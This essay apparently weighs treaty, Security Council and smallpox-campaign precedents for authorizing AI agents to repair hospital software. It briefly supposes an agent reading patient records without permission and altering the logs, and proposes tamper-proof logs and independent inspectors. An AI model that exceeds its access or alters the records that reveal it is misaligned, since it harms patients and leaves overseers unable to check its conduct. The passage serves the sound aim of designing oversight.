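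The ozone hole still varies with the weather. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept cold air in place. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000. NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

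States have also broken the rules. In 2018, scientists sampling the air detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have phased out. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says the gas came mainly from factories in northeastern China, while WMO's *Expanding the Watch* mentions that several regions may have contributed. Emissions then fell significantly. Because the scientists had sampled the air, the discovery did not depend on a government's report about its own factories.

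That kind of checking is still incomplete. In Kigali, the parties discussed new monitoring stations, especially for the global South, but couldn't agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also considered HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report. They asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily.

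The rules themselves also have a gap, because the Protocol's definition of production excludes feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up entirely to make other chemicals. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) finds that about 3.6% of feedstock production typically escapes, compared with the 0.5% in its reference scenario. If leaks continue at that rate, they could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

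The phase-out of CFCs also created a new problem, because many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone in the same way but warm the climate strongly. The parties responded in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which gradually cuts HFCs. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, and Algeria, Libya and Sudan were among the 22 that had not, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The amendment's limits on trade with non-parties do not begin until 2033, so these states have had little commercial reason to ratify sooner. Even so, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties to the amendment met their first targets.

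### An adjustment power for software repair

Under the Protocol, each government closes or converts its own factories under its own laws, and no outside agent is sent to its territory. The treaty mainly obliges governments to stop doing something that harms others, so it resembles the harm-avoidance floor more than a mandate to repair the world. It is therefore a poor precedent for giving an outside actor permission to act, though it does offer a useful example of how to revise shared rules without asking every parliament each time.

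A software-repair treaty would need such revisions often. Suppose the parties have let AI agents into listed hospital and power-grid networks, and after a year one repair shuts down the patient monitors on a ward. Most parties now want a hospital engineer to approve every repair. Under an adjustment clause modelled on Article 2(9), they could impose this requirement on all the agents' work by a two-thirds vote, and whoever ran the agents would have to comply everywhere. Other parties may want the agents to enter water plants too, or to read patient records for signs of an attack. These new tasks and powers would need an amendment, as adding a new chemical does under the Montreal Protocol. Because software repair is separable, the agents could work in the water plants of states that ratified the amendment and stay out of those in other states.

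The division is imperfect, because a stricter approval rule protects hospitals from bad repairs but could leave a country with few engineers exposed for longer to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. That country would have a legitimate complaint if wealthier states outvoted it. The double majority could help by requiring one majority among the states that supply the AI systems and another among the states whose networks the systems enter. Richer parties could also pay for engineers, backups and the replacement of machines too old to repair, as with the Multilateral Fund, and a state that did not receive the money could be excused from some of its duties.

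Loosening the mandate by majority vote would be much riskier. States could agree in advance to accept such votes, as the parties to the Protocol agreed to obey limits that had not yet been set. But a government that loses a vote on CFCs has to carry out the decision itself, so it can delay, and the other parties must then persuade or penalize it. An AI agent that already had a hospital's passwords could start its new work on the day the vote took effect, even if the government objected. A cautious treaty would therefore let a majority narrow what the agents may do, but require each state's separate consent to widen it.

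The timing would also have to change. A contested adjustment to the Protocol normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, with six months of notice before the meeting and six months of delay afterwards. That delay is reasonable for a factory that needs new equipment, but attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw within days, and an AI agent that keeps breaking the machines it repairs should be stopped the same day. The supervisor would need the power to halt or restrict agents at once, while the parties could keep the long notice period for changes that require new staff or equipment.

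Checking an AI agent's compliance would be harder than checking compliance with the ozone treaty. Winds mix CFCs through the air, so a distant station can detect emissions from a factory that breaks the rules. If an agent reads patient records without permission, the traces may exist only on the hospital's network, and the agent may be able to alter them. Hospitals would need logs that the agent cannot change and an inspector who does not depend on the agent's reports.

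If every state had joined a cooling-fleet treaty with an adjustment clause, two thirds of the parties could change the amount of cooling for everyone, and no single government could block the change. Outvoted states would have consented to the procedure but not to the decision. However, every state would have to join first, and that took the Protocol 22 years, even with trade limits and a fund.

The existing ozone treaties may also restrict the fleet. The Vienna Convention obliges its parties to take appropriate measures against harm from human activities that are likely to modify the ozone layer, and some particles that could cool the planet, such as sulphates, can speed up ozone loss. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the effects of injecting particles into the stratosphere among the subjects of the latest assessment by the parties' scientific advisory panel,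 due in full at the end of 2026. The organizers of the cooling would thus have to deal with obligations to protect ozone as well as objections about rainfall.

### Whether ozone was an unusually easy problem

Critics of the comparison object that the ozone problem was much easier than most global problems. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate. Affordable substitutes became available. Every country also had much to gain, because a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and crop damage. American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain far more than it spent, even if it acted alone. On this view, the Protocol mostly helped governments do what was already in their interest, and its voting rules would achieve little on a problem where governments' interests conflict.

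Defenders of the comparison can answer that the treaty created some of these advantages. When governments signed it in 1987, manufacturers had no proven replacement for many uses. The prospect of a shrinking market for CFCs then gave companies a reason to invest in alternatives. The search continues for some uses. At a July 2026 meeting, delegates discussed letting civil aviation use a halon for up to 50 more years, according to the trade publication Refindustry. The parties also needed trade limits and a fund because not all governments saw joining as plainly in their interest.

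The Kigali Amendment is better evidence for the defenders, because its main benefit is a cooler climate. Every country gets that benefit whether or not it cuts its own HFCs, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Most states ratified anyway. But Kigali used an existing fund and existing trade rules, and it dealt largely with the same industries. Its record suggests that states can later extend a working treaty to a harder task, but it doesn't show that they could have built a treaty for that task from the beginning.

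The Protocol still does not handle every ozone problem. It does not yet control nitrous oxide, which also damages the ozone layer. Much of this gas comes from fertilized soil on millions of farms, for which no simple replacement exists. Refindustry reports that a proposal to bring nitrous oxide under the Protocol failed in July 2026 because the parties could not reach consensus. The parties cannot use the adjustment power instead, because it applies only to chemicals already on the controlled list. Even if they overrode objections and voted to add nitrous oxide, the amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

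Software repair has some of the features that made CFCs manageable. Many hospitals use products from the same few companies, so one repair can protect thousands of them, and each country gains from safer hospitals even if its neighbours do nothing. However, intelligence services use security flaws to spy, so some governments would lose something when AI agents repaired them. The cooling fleet looks harder, because some countries might lose rainfall while others gained milder summers. A government that expected a failed monsoon would have no reason to accept in advance whatever two thirds of the others decided.

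## What can the UN Security Council authorize, and who can end the permission?

The Security Council can bind all UN members because they agreed in advance to carry out its decisions, the kind of commitment that would be hard to obtain for a cooling treaty. It has used this power to permit wars, order sanctions and put foreign administrators in charge of territories. It could probably permit some AI programmes too, as long as no permanent member vetoed it. Stopping a programme could be harder than starting it, because a permanent member can also veto the decision to stop.

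### How the Council makes a binding decision

Under Article 24 of the Charter, the Council acts on behalf of all UN members on peace and security. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order non-military measures, such as trade sanctions, under Article 41. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", so the Council has wide discretion over when these powers apply.

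Whether a resolution binds states depends largely on its wording. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) explains that the Council can use Chapter VII without mentioning it, and that a resolution that does mention it may still contain non-binding requests. The verb "decides" usually signals a duty under Article 25, but if the Council only "urged" states to admit the repair agents, they could lawfully refuse.

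A permanent member can abstain to let a plan through without endorsing it. Abstentions do not count as vetoes, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971.

Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other treaty. This could matter for the cooling fleet, because releasing its particles might conflict with duties to protect the ozone layer. But permission to fly the fleet does not oblige a state to fly it, so it is unclear whether Article 103 would help. In a 2007 case about a man whom British troops had detained in Iraq, Britain's highest court held that the article also covers authorizations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the detainee in 2011. It presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless the Council clearly says so. A careful cooling mandate would therefore name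 any treaty duties it was meant to override.

### Why the Council relies on volunteers

The Charter generally forbids states to threaten or use force. *Collective Security*, an encyclopedia entry, lists exceptions for self-defence and for force that the Council uses or authorizes. The founders expected members to supply the Council with troops under special agreements, but Cold War rivals could not agree on the terms, and no state ever signed one.

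The Council instead authorizes willing states to act. According to *Security Council authorization of member states to use force*, lawyers now generally accept that the original scheme is unworkable, even though the Charter provides no clear legal basis for this substitute. The UN runs its own peacekeeping missions, but these normally depend on the host government's consent.

An AI programme would have the same problem. The Council has no aircraft, advanced AI models or engineers to repair hospital software, so it would have to authorize states that have them. Those states would choose whether to take part and would have their own interests. The Council would control them mainly through the text of the mandate.

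### Iraq, Libya and Gaza

Three resolutions show how much these texts can vary. In each, the Council authorized "all necessary" means or measures, the usual diplomatic phrase for permission to use force.

| | Resolution 678 (Iraq, 1990) | Resolution 1973 (Libya, 2011) | Resolution 2803 (Gaza, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention | 10 for, 5 abstentions | 13 for, 2 abstentions |
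| Who may act | States cooperating with Kuwait's government | States that notify the Secretary-General | The Board of Peace and states working with it |
| Task | Free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area | Protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone | Run a transitional administration, rebuild Gaza and disarm armed groups |
| Main limits | No force if Iraq complied by 15 January 1991 | No foreign occupation force | Respect international law and consult closely with Egypt and Israel |
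| End date | None | None | 31 December 2027 |
| Reporting | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | Immediately, through the Secretary-General | In writing, every six months |

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out by the end of February 1991. The Council did not repeal Resolution 678, which had authorized the coalition to use force. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq without a new authorization. The British government argued that the old one had revived because the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended it and Iraq had broken the ceasefire's disarmament terms. Opponents replied that the Council had authorized the liberation of Kuwait, and that only the Council could decide what should follow a breach twelve years later. The Secretary-General agreed with a reporter that the war was illegal (Chesterman 2025). The British argument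 would have been much harder to make if Resolution 678 had contained an end date.

The Libyan mandate had a narrower purpose. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorized states to protect civilians under threat of attack. It had never before permitted force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. NATO aircraft stopped the advance, then kept bombing for seven months while the rebels took the capital. France also airdropped weapons to rebel fighters.

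Russia, China and others objected that NATO had turned a mission to protect civilians into one to overthrow the government. NATO governments answered that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them, and that the Council had permitted all necessary measures. The resolution's text lends some support to both sides, since it rules out occupation but doesn't mention overthrowing the government. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the limited intervention had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change.

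The Council ended the authorization on 31 October 2011, eleven days after Gaddafi's death. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were leading the operation, and any of them could have vetoed a resolution to end it earlier. Russia cited the Libya operation when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. Brazil proposed that the Council monitor more closely how states use such authorizations.

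### The Gaza mandate

In November 2025 the Council endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) "welcomes" the Board of Peace, a new body outside the UN, as a transitional administration. It also authorizes the Board and participating states to establish an armed International Stabilization Force. The list of tasks ends with any additional tasks "necessary to support and implement" the plan, so the Board can judge for itself much of what it is allowed to do.

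China and Russia abstained. China's representative complained that the text was vague about how the Board would be structured and gave the UN no effective part in it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Russia warned that enforcing peace could make the force a party to the conflict. It had prepared a rival draft with closer UN involvement, but let the American one pass. Southey's *The Security Council as Architect?* (2025) reports that Russia pointed to support for the American text from the Palestinian Authority and many Arab and Muslim states.

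The Board was formed in January 2026 under a charter that does not mention Gaza. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) explains that the charter names Trump personally as chairman, for no fixed term. He invites the members, the Board's decisions need his approval, and he has the final say on how to interpret the charter. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that the administration would turn the Board from a public international organization into a nongovernmental one. So the holder of a Council mandate can apparently change its own legal form without returning to the Council. The drafters of an AI mandate would have to guard against similar changes, such as a rival buying the company that operates the AI.

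The strongest objection is that the Council imposed an administration on Gaza without asking the Palestinians. Southey contrasts this with East Timor, whose people had just voted for independence in a referendum when the UN began governing it in 1999. The Palestinians, Southey adds, were left waiting for statehood until the Palestinian Authority had completed reforms. Pakistan and Sierra Leone raised similar objections in the Council but voted for the resolution. Wilde, an expert quoted by Middle East Eye, goes further and argues that the authorization is void because the Council cannot override a people's right to determine its own future.

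The resolution records that the parties accepted the plan, and the Palestinian Authority backed it, which supporters could cite as evidence of consent. But the Authority did not control Gaza, and Just Security notes that Palestinians have no formal representation on the Board. Acceptance of a ceasefire plan is also weaker evidence of Palestinians' consent than a referendum on who should govern them.

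The mandate has been slow to produce results. Board officials envisaged a force of 20,000, but Israel did not clear the first troops to enter until 29 November 2026, more than a year after the vote. Global Issues reports that Israel described them as an initial pilot "with one mission: disarming Hamas". The Council had also tasked the force with protecting civilians, but that was not part of the pilot's mission. Israel's foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026).

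Hamas agreed in July to give up its weapons and hand over the government of Gaza, but it had not disarmed by the end of November. By then, Israel had also not admitted the Palestinian committee that was supposed to run daily services. Local health authorities counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire of October 2025. The Board's representative for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, blamed both sides for the delays and warned the Council that the process could collapse.

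Because Israel controlled the territory, it still had a say over the force after the Council's vote. Repair agents would face a similar limit in a state that rejected them. A resolution could make it lawful for them to enter a hospital's systems, but the hospital would still control the passwords.

### Conditions for a valid delegation

Lawyers often analyse these authorizations as delegations, in which the Council lends others a power it holds under the Charter. UN members gave that power to a body with a particular membership and particular voting rules, so the Council should not be able to give it away entirely.

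In *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999), Danesh Sarooshi argues that the Council must keep overall authority and control, and must be able to change how others use its powers. It has to state the objective clearly, supervise the operation in some way and require reports. The Council must also decide for itself whether a threat to the peace exists, so it could not tell a group of states to use force wherever they saw one.

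Niels Blokker reached similar conclusions in *Is the Authorization Authorized?* (2000), with more attention to practice. He accepted that the Council may authorize coalitions, but only if it retains authority over them. He observed that members had become uneasy about how much freedom they gave the coalition in 1990, and that later mandates tended to have narrower tasks, time limits and stricter reporting requirements. For example, the Council limited France's 1994 deployment to Rwanda to two months.

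By these standards Resolution 678 is weak, since the states it authorized could decide how much force they needed, for how long and towards what kind of regional peace. Resolution 1973 had a clearer objective and required immediate reports, but these did not prevent the argument over what protecting civilians meant. Resolution 2803 is the only one of the three with an end date, yet its tasks are broad and the Council has little say in how the Board works. Southey doubts that this satisfies the rule against delegating powers without proper oversight. The Board's six-monthly reports help the Council only if its members can agree to act on them. The Board has submitted these reports, and in the November one it warned that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026).

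No court routinely reviews whether the Council has exceeded its powers. JURIST suggests that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the Board. The opinion would be influential but would not cancel the mandate.

Tighter Council control can make it harder for people to sue states for harm. Lawyers dispute whether authorized force counts as the Council's own enforcement action, and *Legal Restraints on Security Council Military Enforcement Action* connects this question to who is responsible for the harm. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints against countries with troops in Kosovo, partly because the Council had kept ultimate authority over the force there. The court attributed the conduct to the UN, which generally cannot be sued in national courts. If the Council closely supervised a cooling mandate, a farmer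 whose crops failed under it might find it harder to sue the states that flew the aircraft. The mandate itself would need to provide a fund or a claims body.

### The reverse veto

In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), David Caron described a problem he called the reverse veto. A permanent member ordinarily uses its veto to prevent the Council from acting. But if the Council has already adopted a measure with no end date, the same member can keep it in force by vetoing any resolution to end it, even if the other fourteen members want it to end.

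Sanctions on Iraq became the standard example. The Council imposed them in August 1990 to make Iraq leave Kuwait, then tied them to disarmament after the Gulf War. By the late 1990s, France, Russia and China wanted to ease or end them, while the United States and the United Kingdom insisted on keeping them. Most remained until May 2003, after the US-led invasion of Iraq. The Council had needed nine votes and no veto to impose the sanctions, but the United States or the United Kingdom alone could keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to end them.

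Caron suggested that the Council write the rule for ending a measure into the resolution that creates it. For example, the measure could lapse whenever nine members vote to end it, even if a permanent member objects. This would not amend the Charter, because the permanent members would have accepted the condition when they let the resolution pass. Permanent members that expect to run the operation themselves have little reason to accept the condition, but other members could refuse to vote for the resolution without it.

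An end date is simpler, and the Council now often uses one. In September 2026 it extended the mandate of an international force against gangs in Haiti by six months, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. When such a mandate expires, supporters need nine votes and no veto to renew it, so any permanent member can end the operation by vetoing the renewal.

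Resolution 2803 authorizes the Board until the end of 2027. Before then, the United States, whose president chairs the Board, could veto any attempt to withdraw that authority. Russia or China could then block its renewal. JURIST reports that the Board's charter also dissolves it at the end of each odd-numbered year unless its chairman renews it by 21 November. Trump could therefore let the Board dissolve on the day its UN mandate expires.

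The Council went further in 2015, when it lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear agreement. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. The Council therefore provided that, after a complaint, the old sanctions would return unless it voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. A single Western veto could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed to get the nine votes it needed. Russia and China rejected the result, saying the three governments had no right to trigger the procedure. The wording of a resolution can change what happens when the Council is divided, but governments may still refuse to accept the outcome.

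States can also weaken a measure by ceasing to comply. In June 1998, African leaders announced that from September their countries would ignore the UN's air embargo on Libya unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country for the two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. Both governments agreed in August, and the Council suspended the sanctions the following April. The African leaders could not legally end the sanctions, but they made the reverse veto less useful.

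### Threats other than war

The Council has gradually come to treat more kinds of danger as threats to the peace. *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* argues that nothing in Article 39 limits the Council to a particular conflict or country, so it may also impose general rules against a global threat. Ordinary treaty-making can be too slow in an emergency. Nearly all states have tried to comply with the general rules the Council has already made.

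The clearest precedent is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It required every UN member to pass laws against trafficking in these weapons, secure dangerous materials and report to a committee. Governments disagreed beforehand about whether the Council needed to invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Brazil thought Article 25 was enough to make the duties binding, while the United States wanted to invoke Chapter VII but said the draft "is not about enforcement". The Council invoked Chapter VII but gave no outside body the right to enter a country and do the work.

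The Council has been more cautious with disease. In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, which about 130 countries sponsored, it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It asked governments to send doctors and supplies and to lift travel bans that hindered the response, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or order anyone to act. The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's support, created the UN's emergency health mission, which worked alongside the affected governments.

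Climate change has divided the Council. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to include climate risks in the UN's work on preventing conflict. The draft would not have cut emissions or permitted anyone to alter the weather. It had 113 sponsors, and twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia and India argued that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country takes part.

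*The Legal Nature of the Security Council* warns that states may stop complying if the Council routinely acts like a world legislature. The risk would be greater with an AI mandate than with Resolution 1540, because each government wrote and enforced its own laws under that resolution.

### A Council mandate for software repair or cooling

The Council could probably treat attacks on hospitals and power grids as a threat to the peace, especially if they crossed borders and killed people. A resolution modelled on 1540 could then oblige every government to repair critical software by a deadline, and let each decide whether to invite AI agents or send engineers. This seems the most promising use of the Council's powers in the software case, because it creates a duty to fix the problem without giving foreign AI agents a right of entry.

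The Council might also authorize a repair agent to enter the networks of a state that refused consent, as a measure under Article 41. That article gives examples of measures short of armed force, including cutting communications, and an international criminal tribunal ruled in 1995 that the list isn't exhaustive. But sending in a repair agent would be a large extension of the article. If the refusing state's neighbours could protect their own networks, the Council would have trouble explaining why the intrusion was necessary.

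A resolution could also oblige every UN member not to interfere with the cooling fleet's aircraft, but one looks unlikely. In 2021 Russia vetoed a request for reports about climate risks, and in September 2026 the American government told the Council that it now opposes global governance of AI. Either country could veto the resolution before the members had discussed how much to cool.

The mandate's duration would pose a different problem for each programme. A repair mandate could safely expire after a year or two, because the hospitals would keep the repairs already made. If a veto blocked renewal, at worst new flaws would stay open until someone else fixed them. Participating states could also let the agents continue under a separate agreement.

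If the cooling fleet's mandate expired, the planet could warm rapidly, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two while the greenhouse gases whose warming they mask remain much longer. If the Council had to renew the mandate every year, a single permanent member could ground the fleet by vetoing renewal, or demand concessions in exchange for its vote. Without an end date, a permanent member could veto any resolution to stop the flights, even if other countries' harvests were failing.

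Caron's idea could help with this. The Council could allow nine votes to end the cooling, with no veto, and require the fleet to then reduce its releases gradually over a period fixed in advance, perhaps ten years. The supervising scientific board could still order faster cuts if the particles proved more harmful than the warming. Such a clause would prevent one government from prolonging the programme or stopping it overnight. But nine governments could still end a programme that many others had come to depend on, so the Council might want to require more than nine votes.

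### Acting without the Council

If the Council refuses, a coalition might claim that the emergency justifies acting anyway. The best-known case is Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia, where government forces were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without asking the Council for authorization, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Russia proposed a resolution condemning the bombing, but only three of the Council's fifteen members voted for it.

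The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the war was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Critics feared that powerful states would use the same reasoning whenever a veto blocked them. In April 2000, a summit of developing countries rejected the so-called right of humanitarian intervention as having no basis in the Charter.

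The commission used "legitimate" to mean roughly that the war was morally justified, not that NATO had a moral right to decide for others. A coalition could perhaps justify one rescue without gaining a general right to rule. Kosovo is also a poor analogy for the cooling fleet because NATO acted against the government responsible for the abuses, though its bombs also killed civilians. The fleet would change the weather of countries that had done nothing wrong, and its organizers would have to keep it running for decades.

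The General Assembly offers a more widely accepted route. Under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, it can take up a matter when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it may recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat to the peace.

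States used the procedure after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Peters recounts in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia had repeatedly vetoed resolutions about its own military activities there. Eleven Council members voted to call an emergency session, and 141 states then demanded that Russia withdraw. Russia stayed, since the demand was not binding. Peters also discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Council holds its powers in trust for the international community, so a permanent member breaches its duty when it vetoes a resolution out of self-interest. But such a veto still takes effect, and no other body can set it aside.

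Uniting for Peace would therefore not entitle the cooling fleet to override the governments that objected. It could be more useful for the repair agents, which need only the consent of the states they enter. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force and stationed it in Egypt with the Egyptian government's agreement. Egypt withdrew its agreement in May 1967, less than three weeks before the next war with Israel, and the troops left. On the same terms, any government could join an Assembly programme of software repair without waiting for the permanent members, and could expel the agents even when its hospitals most needed them.

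## Have states set up joint bodies that carry out global projects themselves?

States have carried out global projects through joint bodies at least twice. They eradicated smallpox through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and built the first global network of communications satellites through Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Both cases resemble an AI mandate more than the Montreal Protocol does, because vaccinators and engineers did the work directly.

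The organizers still needed each government's permission to work on its territory. That permission was enough for satellite dishes, but it did not settle what a vaccinator could do to a person who refused. In South Asia in the 1970s, some vaccinators used force.

### Two votes on smallpox

Smallpox was a viral disease that left many survivors scarred or blind. In 1967 it still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of them. The industrialized countries had eliminated it within their borders by the 1950s, but they had to keep vaccinating because travellers kept bringing it back.

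WHO's members set its policies in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes how slowly they agreed to pursue eradication. WHO's first director-general proposed it in 1953, but the Assembly rejected it as unrealistic two years later. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it again. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from spreading at home in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but infected travellers still arrived from Afghanistan and Iran. Zhdanov thought the world could eradicate the disease within ten years.

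The Assembly voted unanimously for eradication in May 1959. It recommended that infected countries organize vaccination campaigns and asked the director-general to urge them to do so and offer technical advice. The resolution did not order any government to act and contained no rule about people who refused the vaccine.

It also came with almost no money. WHO's staff had estimated that vaccinating everyone in the infected countries would cost about $98 million, at ten cents a person, but WHO planned to spend less than $200,000 on smallpox in 1960. None of the delegates mentioned the gap. For the next seven years, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on eradication, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history.

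In 1966 the director-general asked for $2.4 million for a stronger programme, within a WHO budget of $51.5 million. Four of the five largest contributors (the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and France) supported smaller budgets. France's delegate argued that WHO's spending should not grow faster than the economies of its main funders. Many poorer countries, which would receive most of the help, wanted the full amount. The budget needed 58 votes, two thirds of those cast, and got 60, with 26 against and 12 abstentions. The Assembly had never passed a budget by a narrower margin.

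The sum was small compared with what rich countries already spent on the disease. The American share would be about $800,000 a year, while the United States estimated that its routine smallpox vaccination cost $20 million a year, and a later study found the true figure was closer to $150 million. Price alone therefore does not explain the resistance, which seems to have come partly from delegates' private doubts that eradication was possible.

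A unanimous vote to let AI agents repair the world's hospital software would achieve little if nobody paid for the agents or for engineers to check their work, just as the 1959 resolution achieved little at first.

### From mass vaccination to house searches

The intensified smallpox programme began on 1 January 1967, when the disease was still endemic in 31 countries and territories. National governments ran the campaigns with tens of thousands of their own health workers. WHO supplied vaccine, money and advisers, whose number grew to more than a hundred. WHO could not compel governments to do what they had voted for in the World Health Assembly, so its staff relied on persuasion and sometimes went directly to heads of state.

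Host governments also decided where WHO staff could go. India insisted that foreign epidemiologists work in teams of mixed nationality (Bhattacharya, 2008, *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*). It generally did not let WHO employees run operations in its eastern border districts, according to *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in infected areas. But staff in western and central Africa found that smallpox spread less easily than expected, and that they could stop an outbreak by finding it early and vaccinating the people around it. According to the article *Smallpox*, this became known as ring vaccination because the organizers mapped circles of priority around each patient.

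In northern India, where people lived close together and travelled far, ring vaccination worked only after searches for cases became much more thorough. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes the method the campaign's managers developed from late 1973. In each national search, more than 120,000 Indian health workers went village by village at first, and later house by house. They showed people a photograph of a child with smallpox, asked about similar rashes and announced a reward for reporting a case.

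After a search worker found a case, a separate team numbered the houses in the village and listed every resident by name before vaccinating anyone, so that fewer people could hide. Four guards took turns watching the patient's house. They nailed all but one door shut and vaccinated every visitor. Other teams searched for more cases up to ten kilometres away.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. International commissions then checked the formerly infected countries, and the World Health Assembly endorsed the finding of eradication in May 1980. Infected countries had spent about $200 million on the campaign and international donors $98 million. By one estimate, the United States recoups its entire contribution every 26 days.

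Smallpox was unusually well suited to such a project. Animals did not carry it, its rash was easy to recognize, and the vaccine gave long protection and withstood heat. The campaign could also end, whereas software repair never will, because programmers introduce flaws whenever they write new code. A repair mandate would therefore need renewal for as long as hospitals use computers.

### People who refused

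Some people in India feared that the vaccine would anger the goddess Shitala Mata. Others, including many Muslims and indigenous Adivasi people, had reasons to distrust officials who came to their doors. KFF Health News' *Zero Pox!* (2023), a podcast, interviews two doctors who met such resistance in the state of Bihar. Bhakti Dastane posted two uniformed police officers at the end of a road to stop people from running away, though she says she never used physical force. Steve Jones held a woman's arm and vaccinated her as she resisted, and angry villagers then knocked him to the ground. Both doctors regret what they did.

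Historians describe worse cases. In 1975, health officials and police drove to a tribal family's house in Bihar at midnight, broke down the door, held down members of the family and vaccinated them, according to the historian Paul Greenough, cited in Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. Bhattacharya told KFF Health News that police or paramilitary forces encircled Adivasi villages while Indian and foreign workers pulled people out of hiding and vaccinated them.

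Bhattacharya concludes from WHO's unpublished papers that force was the exception. But the same papers suggest that WHO's staff carefully planned forcible vaccination with politicians, soldiers and police, and that almost everyone involved later played down these links. The abuses are therefore hard to blame only on a few overtired vaccinators.

The case for compulsion is stronger for smallpox than for most of medicine, because a person who caught it could infect and kill others. Vaccination also carried a risk, but a much smaller one. In the United States in 1968, about 14 million vaccinations caused nine deaths. Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017), in *Considering the “public” in public health*, accept that the Indian campaign eradicated a global killer but argue that coercion, forcible vaccination and quarantine stripped individuals of their human rights.

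How much the force achieved is also uncertain. The US National Library of Medicine's *Obstacles and Struggle* reports that WHO's leaders, after much debate, forcibly vaccinated an Indian religious leader, which opened the way to vaccinating his followers. Elsewhere, forcible vaccination caused riots. Bhattacharya maintains that any public health goal can be achieved without force if the organizers have enough money, time and humility. Dastane's experience partly supports his view. One head of a family considered vaccination a curse, but he let her vaccinate the whole household after she had spent several days visiting. It is impossible to know now whether such patience would have worked in every village while the disease was still spreading.

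The Assembly had authorized a campaign and India's government had joined it, but neither fact made it permissible to hold down the woman whom Jones vaccinated. The 1959 resolution gave no guidance on restraining people, so officials, police and vaccinators decided the matter among themselves.

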